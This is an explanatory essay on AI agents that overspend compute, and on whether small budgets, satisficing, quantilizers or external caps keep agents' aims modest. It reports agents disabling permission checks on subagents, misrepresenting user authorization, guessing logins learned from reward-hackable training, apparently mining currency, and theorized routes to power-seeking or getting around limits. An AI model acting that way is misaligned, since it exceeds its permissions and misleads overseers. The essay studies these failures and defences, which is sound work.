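| ROME | Unclear | Where the currency went, and which tasks led to mining |

An agent may fail to stop because of a faulty stopping rule in a program or a habit the model learned in training. Either failure can use the same amount of compute, but developers would fix the first by editing the program and the second by changing the training.

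An agent that misreads a task does reason about it, but from a wrong belief about its size or about what the user permits. A more capable agent should make fewer mistakes like the one on DN42, where simple arithmetic would have shown that the plan was absurd. The Codex mistake may not disappear, because the agent's plan worked. Greater ability would have made the agent better at carrying out the plan, but wouldn't have shown it that dev112 didn't want to pay.

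### Why these cases don't give a rate

Cyera's much larger collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, draws on more than 7,200 public reports of AI incidents. The company verified 344 in which agents harmed organizations between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of them with no outside attacker involved. The outcomes include deleted databases, service outages and runaway spending. But 344 out of 7,200 is a share of published incidents, not of all agent runs, most of which never lead to a report.

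The same number of public reports can fit very different rates of runaway bills. Suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks in a month and two runaway bills become public. If one victim in five writes about it, there were ten such bills, or one per million tasks. If only one in 500 does, there were a thousand, or one per 10,000 tasks.

People are also much more likely to notice large amounts of extra compute. dev112 found the extra calls because they cost hundreds of dollars, and Alibaba's firewall caught ROME because mining produces recognizable traffic. An agent that spends $3 on a $1 task will rarely attract attention, although such waste could easily cost more in total. Some surprising bills also have other causes. InfoQ describes a small agency that was charged $14,000 for a single day of Claude use after attackers stole its access keys.

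Estimating how often such cases occur requires monitoring ordinary runs as well as the ones that go wrong. Anthropic does this for its own staff's use of its models. The Claude Mythos 5.1 system card reports that the model started subagents with permission checks switched off and sometimes misrepresented what a user had authorized in order to finish a task. Such over-eager actions made up less than 0.01% of responses and were less common than with Mythos 5. These actions concern permissions more than compute, though starting subagents can involve both.

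Even if such actions are rare in individual responses, they can occur in a noticeable share of tasks that involve many responses. If 0.01% of responses contained one, independently of each other, about 2% of tasks with 200 responses would include at least one.

Anthropic also found a likely source of some of this behaviour. Around half of the environments in which it trained the model to use a computer either rewarded cheating or made it possible. Some rewarded guessing login details, and the model then did this in other situations too. Earlier models hadn't been able to find these ways to cheat, so Anthropic hadn't known about them. It has removed the environments until it can fix them. An agent trained this way might well try any key it finds in a folder, even if it has no goal of getting more resources.

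Anthropic's automated tests of the model's behaviour also have gaps, which the company says include very long runs, work with several agents and impossible tasks. The accounting agent got into trouble over a record it apparently couldn't repair, and dev112's agent was one of ten working on a long job.

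## Whether a limited compute budget keeps an agent's aims modest

A working spending cap would have ended the accounting agent's run after a few dollars. Some people think a small compute budget also limits an agent's aims, so that an agent with little capacity to search will attempt little. *Bounded ambition* means aiming only at modest outcomes and stopping once they are reached. The case for expecting it rests mainly on how amortized policies work.

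### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An amortized policy computes a fixed amount at each step.
2. It can therefore do only a limited amount of optimization at runtime.
3. A system with this limit reaches only for outcomes like those in its training.
4. So it has bounded ambition.

Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* best supports the third premise with its claim that an amortized policy stays close to its training data however much compute it gets, though it doesn't set the argument out this way. If dangerous actions have almost no probability in the dataset, a more exact model should avoid them more reliably, so better training would make the system safer. The main remaining danger is that the network generalizes badly and assigns a dangerous action too much probability. Millidge also expected compute to bring sharply diminishing returns.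 In theory, developers could then work out before release how the agent would behave in new situations.

A commenter doubted that last step because the scaling laws Millidge relied on describe how well a model does on data like its training data. They may not predict what it does in new situations, and nobody can list all the ones it might encounter.

### Small steps in a long loop

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, but many small steps can add up to any computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one symbol, writes one symbol and moves one square at a time. With enough steps and tape, it can run any program. A language-model agent can use its written text and saved files as the tape. If the agent needs 1,000 tokens to think of an option and compare it with the best so far, it can examine 500 options in a session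 of 500,000 tokens.

Another commenter on Millidge's post pointed to AutoGPT, an early program that ran a language model in a loop, as a sign that people would build planners on top of amortized policies. A third worried about a more efficient combination. The network would propose a few broad strategies and a planner would pick one, then the two would repeat the process for tactics and finally for single moves. With five options at each of ten levels, the planner makes 50 evaluations to choose one of $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, detailed plans. This works only if the planner can identify early which broad strategy contains a good plan, and a trained network may supply that judgement.

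The heavy computation can also happen outside the model, as when an agent writes and runs a short search program. It can also happen before the session begins, as it did for AlphaGo Zero's network and for the lookup table that a planner filled. If the planner was optimizing for a harmful goal, the table's moves will serve that goal, however little compute the table uses.

### Staying close to past behaviour

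An agent that closely imitates ambitious projects will be ambitious, and training data includes many such projects. The internet contains plenty of descriptions of swindles, conquests and plans for world domination, and developers now train agents on projects that take days.

There is a less obvious problem with relying on past behaviour. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often penalize its KL divergence from a base model that imitates human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, asked whether such a penalty would stop a capable agent from taking extreme measures to get reward. They proved that it need not, if the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. The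 proof works roughly like this:

1. The imitator has watched trusted people act. One explanation of their behaviour predicts that they will carry on in the same way.
2. Another predicts that they will carry on until some event happens for the first time, and will then do whatever gets the most reward. Since the event has never happened, both explanations fit the record equally well.
3. The second explanation needs a program that is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$. The imitator therefore gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
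4. An agent that waits for the event and then maximizes reward is doing what the second explanation predicts, so its total penalty is at most about $\Delta$ bits, however long it continues.

If $\Delta$ is 300 bits and the agent then writes a million tokens, the penalty averages 0.0003 bits per token. The bound on the penalty doesn't depend on how long the imitator watched. A longer record only makes the simplest event still to come more complicated, and that complexity grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

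The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that an agent can find it. Finding it may take a lot of search, so a tight compute budget could still prevent the outcome. Real networks also only approximate the ideal imitator. When Cohen and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, the agent still exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. It counts against Millidge's expectation that a more exact model of past behaviour is safer in new situations, but leaves open whether weak search protects against the outcome. Cohen and colleagues propose a base model that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, though so far this would take too much computation to run.

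### Strength and scope

The inference from weak optimization to modest aims confuses strength with *scope*, which is how much of the world an agent tries to affect. The two can come in any combination:

| | Small scope | Vast scope |
|---|---|---|
| Weak optimization | A courier drives the usual route | A chain letter asks each reader to send ten copies |
| Strong optimization | A solver finds the best schedule for 30 jobs | A planner redesigns a whole country's deliveries |

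Writing a chain letter takes little skill, but if everyone obeyed it, the eighth round would consist of 100 million letters. Most people throw such letters away, so the writer's weakness does give some protection, but only by making the writer fail at an aim that isn't modest.

Poor reasoning can even enlarge an agent's plans, as it did when an agent rented far too many servers to scan DN42.

A small task may also have no natural stopping point. Suppose an agent has to maximize the probability that a parcel reaches the office, and it can hire several couriers to carry identical parcels. If each courier independently arrives 95% of the time, the chance that at least one parcel arrives is 99.75% with two couriers and about 99.99% with three. Since the chance never reaches 100%, the agent always has a reason to hire another courier unless someone specifies what probability is high enough.

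### Agents that settle for good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any option that meets a threshold, whereas a *maximizer* seeks the best one. An agent that needs only a 99% chance of delivering the parcel could stop after two couriers. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that satisficing is less reassuring than it sounds.

Armstrong's satisficer is content once its expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) reaches a set level. If it wants nine paperclips, a 90% chance of ten is enough. A maximizer with the same utility function $U$ always makes the choice with the highest expected utility, so

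$$E(U\mid\text{a maximizer exists})\ \ge\ E(U\mid\text{a satisficer exists}),$$

unless other agents punish it for being a maximizer. The satisficer can therefore reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. If a good plan is hard to work out and the transformation is easy, this may be the easiest way. A small compute budget makes the problem worse, because an agent that can't find a good plan itself has more to gain from creating something that can.

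A commenter gave an example in which the satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips from a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight paperclips or goes through to a second round, where the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expectation before the toss is $(8+9)/2=8.5$, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, giving her an expectation of $(8+10)/2=9$. Another commenter replied that she needn't rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy in advance, since she can plan to refuse the nine. She would still be acting like a maximizer under that plan.

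In most situations, however, several options meet the threshold, and the satisficer has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer to any of the others. The title of Armstrong's post is therefore too strong for the general case. The satisficer has no reason to *avoid* becoming a maximizer, but that doesn't mean it wants to become one, and what it does depends on how it breaks ties. *Reflective stability*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, similarly says that a satisficer would approve of building another satisficer but may also approve of building a maximizer.

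Other readers objected to the definition. A gamble with a $10^{-100}$ chance of producing $10^{101}$ paperclips yields ten on average, so Armstrong's satisficer accepts it. An agent that values only the first nine paperclips rejects it, because a win would be worth no more than nine. Armstrong regards this agent as a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It wouldn't fill the world with paperclips, but it might count its nine over and over to become slightly more certain that they were there.

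One reader suggested that a satisficer might avoid taking over the world because people would resist and might defeat it, whereas they would probably grant a modest request. This is a good reason for a weak agent to keep its aims small, but it no longer applies if the agent becomes strong enough to win. Another reader thought the more practical danger was a satisficer that builds a maximizing helper to gather resources. The helper may carry on after the satisficer has met its own goal and stopped.

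Armstrong later described an agent that avoids some of these problems. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), the agent wants its expected utility to fall between a lower and an upper limit, so it has a reason not to create a maximizer that would overshoot. But it may also prefer not to learn what its plan will produce. Suppose the limits are 9 and 11 paperclips, and the plan will produce either 0 or 20 with equal probability. The expectation is 10, which is within the limits. If the agent finds out which it will be, the expectation becomes 0 or 20, both outside the limits.

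### Quantilizers

A threshold restricts what an agent achieves but not how it does so. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule that also restricts the method. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution $\gamma$ of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls the result a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

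Each action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the rest are never chosen. If $c(a)\ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, the expected harm is therefore

$$\sum_{a\,\in\,\text{top}}\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_{a}\gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of an ordinary action, and with $q=0.01$ it is at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if nobody knows in advance what the harm might be. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes Taylor's optimality theorem as the most important part of the work. According to the theorem, if all anyone knows about the harm is that ordinary actions do little of it on average, no rule gets more utility than quantilization for the same worst-case guarantee.

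Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee. The chosen action is one of $n$ ordinary ones, so its harm can't exceed their total harm, and its expected harm is at most $n$ times that of a single ordinary action. A small budget therefore limits the expected harm from an agent that only samples and selects. An agent that searches with more structure can assemble actions that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

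Quantilizing also helps with Armstrong's problem. Building a maximizer may be a good way to meet a threshold, but a quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely do. However, the risk grows with repeated choices. Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 launches a maximizer, and all such actions rank in the top fraction $q$ because maximizers get good results. With $q=0.01$, the chance of a launch is 1% per choice. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one launch is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

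| Fraction $q$ | Chance of a launch, one choice | Chance over 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 10% | over 99.9% |

These figures are upper limits, since some of the harmful actions may rank too low to be chosen. But an agent can easily make 100 choices in one session, and the risk grows even faster when harm requires a combination of actions. If a disaster needs two particular choices, each with an ordinary probability of 1 in 10,000, an ordinary person makes both once in 100 million tries, while a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ could make both as often as once in 10,000.

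MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for it, but assumes that the harms from separate decisions are independent. This assumption fails when a combination of choices causes the harm.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as ordinary. Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes, nine of which require it to keep running. If its objective ranks the ten at random, the best outcome is one of those nine 90% of the time. If all ten count as equally ordinary, a random pick from the best half is also one of those nine 90% of the time. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends power-seeking results like this from maximizers to other decision rules, including quantilizers. Settling for less than the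 best doesn't make an agent avoid power unless it picks from a distribution in which actions that gain power are rare.

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) adds the condition that an action's hidden effects can be harmful but not helpful. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do $100 of hidden good and the other half do $100 of hidden harm. These effects average out to zero, but a quantilizer with $q=0.5$ might keep only the harmful half. In such cases plain imitation is safer. If the hidden harm has a known and tolerable limit, the agent may as well choose the best action. Carey thinks quantilizing could suit tasks where it is enough to do somewhat better than a person, but says experiments would have to show whether any important tasks are like this. One participant in a discussion published by the research group Forethought said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

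### Limits from outside

Developers can also restrict an agent from outside, whatever its aims are. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no spending limit or stopping rule, and the bill came to $47,000. A budget written into the prompt might not have helped, because models often exceed tight budgets set that way. Ye and Tan therefore also have the scaffold track usage after each action and halt the agent when it reaches a limit.

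Each common limit leaves something open:

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per agent | How much one agent reads and writes | More subagents, and search programs that use no tokens |
| Number of turns | How often the loop runs | How much happens in each turn |
| Depth of delegation | How many levels of subagents there are | How many subagents each level has |
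| Spending ceiling | Charges to the accounts it covers | Other accounts, and cheap actions with large effects |
| Stopping rule | Work after a success or a set number of failures | Mistakes in judging success, and programs still running |

Suppose an agent may delegate two levels deep and starts 50 subagents, each of which starts 50 more. That makes 2,551 agents, including the first. If each writes 100,000 tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's price, the session costs about $10,000 and still stays within the depth limit.

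A shared budget closes this gap. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires each agent's own use plus the budgets it gives its subagents to stay within the budget it received. An orchestrator with a million tokens might keep 200,000 and give four subagents 200,000 each. If one of them starts ten more, they have to share its 200,000. If every agent follows this rule, the whole tree can't use more than the original million, however many times its members retry. A program can check the allocation before the first model call.

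A compute budget is harder to enforce than to set, because a scaffold usually receives a call's token count only when the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

Subagents can also spend the same money twice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns from 21 agent frameworks, which shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. In one recurring pattern, several subagents check the remaining budget at once, each finds enough for its own call, and all of them spend it. A program with this flaw overspent in all 30 of Khan's trials, while three properly written versions never did. Khan also warns that a limit on a model's output may not cover its hidden reasoning tokens, although the provider charges for them.

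Lost messages can also let agents exceed their budget. In an example from Zhu and Wang (2026), *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, two agents are each allowed one payment. The second agent pays. The first sends its payment, but the confirmation gets lost, so the controller treats that agent as dead and returns its allowance to the pool. The second agent uses that allowance to pay again, and then the first agent's payment goes through. The agents have made three payments on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang propose treating the money as spent until there is proof that the payment didn't happen.

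Limits on how agents work can greatly reduce token use with little loss in performance. Ye and Tan had one agent write code and another review it, on 70 programming problems. With up to six rounds and no token limit, the pair used an average of 34,606 tokens per problem and solved 60% of the problems. With a limit of three rounds and 50,000 tokens, and regular updates on the remaining budget, they used 3,461 tokens and solved 53%. The difference in success could easily be chance. The average limited run used only 7% of its token allowance, so the limit on rounds and the updates are more likely than the token cap to explain most of the savings. Token use also varied enormously among the runs without these limits, so a few very long ones must account for much of the total.

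A compute limit doesn't limit how much an agent can change, since an agent can email every customer or delete a database for a few cents. Developers can limit this more directly by capping the number of actions. Zhu and Wang suggest budgets such as 20 changes to a live system, with a gateway outside the agent that checks each protected action before it takes effect. The agent also needs permissions that restrict what each change can affect, since a single change may be enough to delete everything.

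A persistent agent may try to get around any of these limits. The follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues suggests that an approved way to report the problem helps. An agent that reaches its spending ceiling should therefore be able to ask a person to raise it, and it shouldn't have access to the key to another account.
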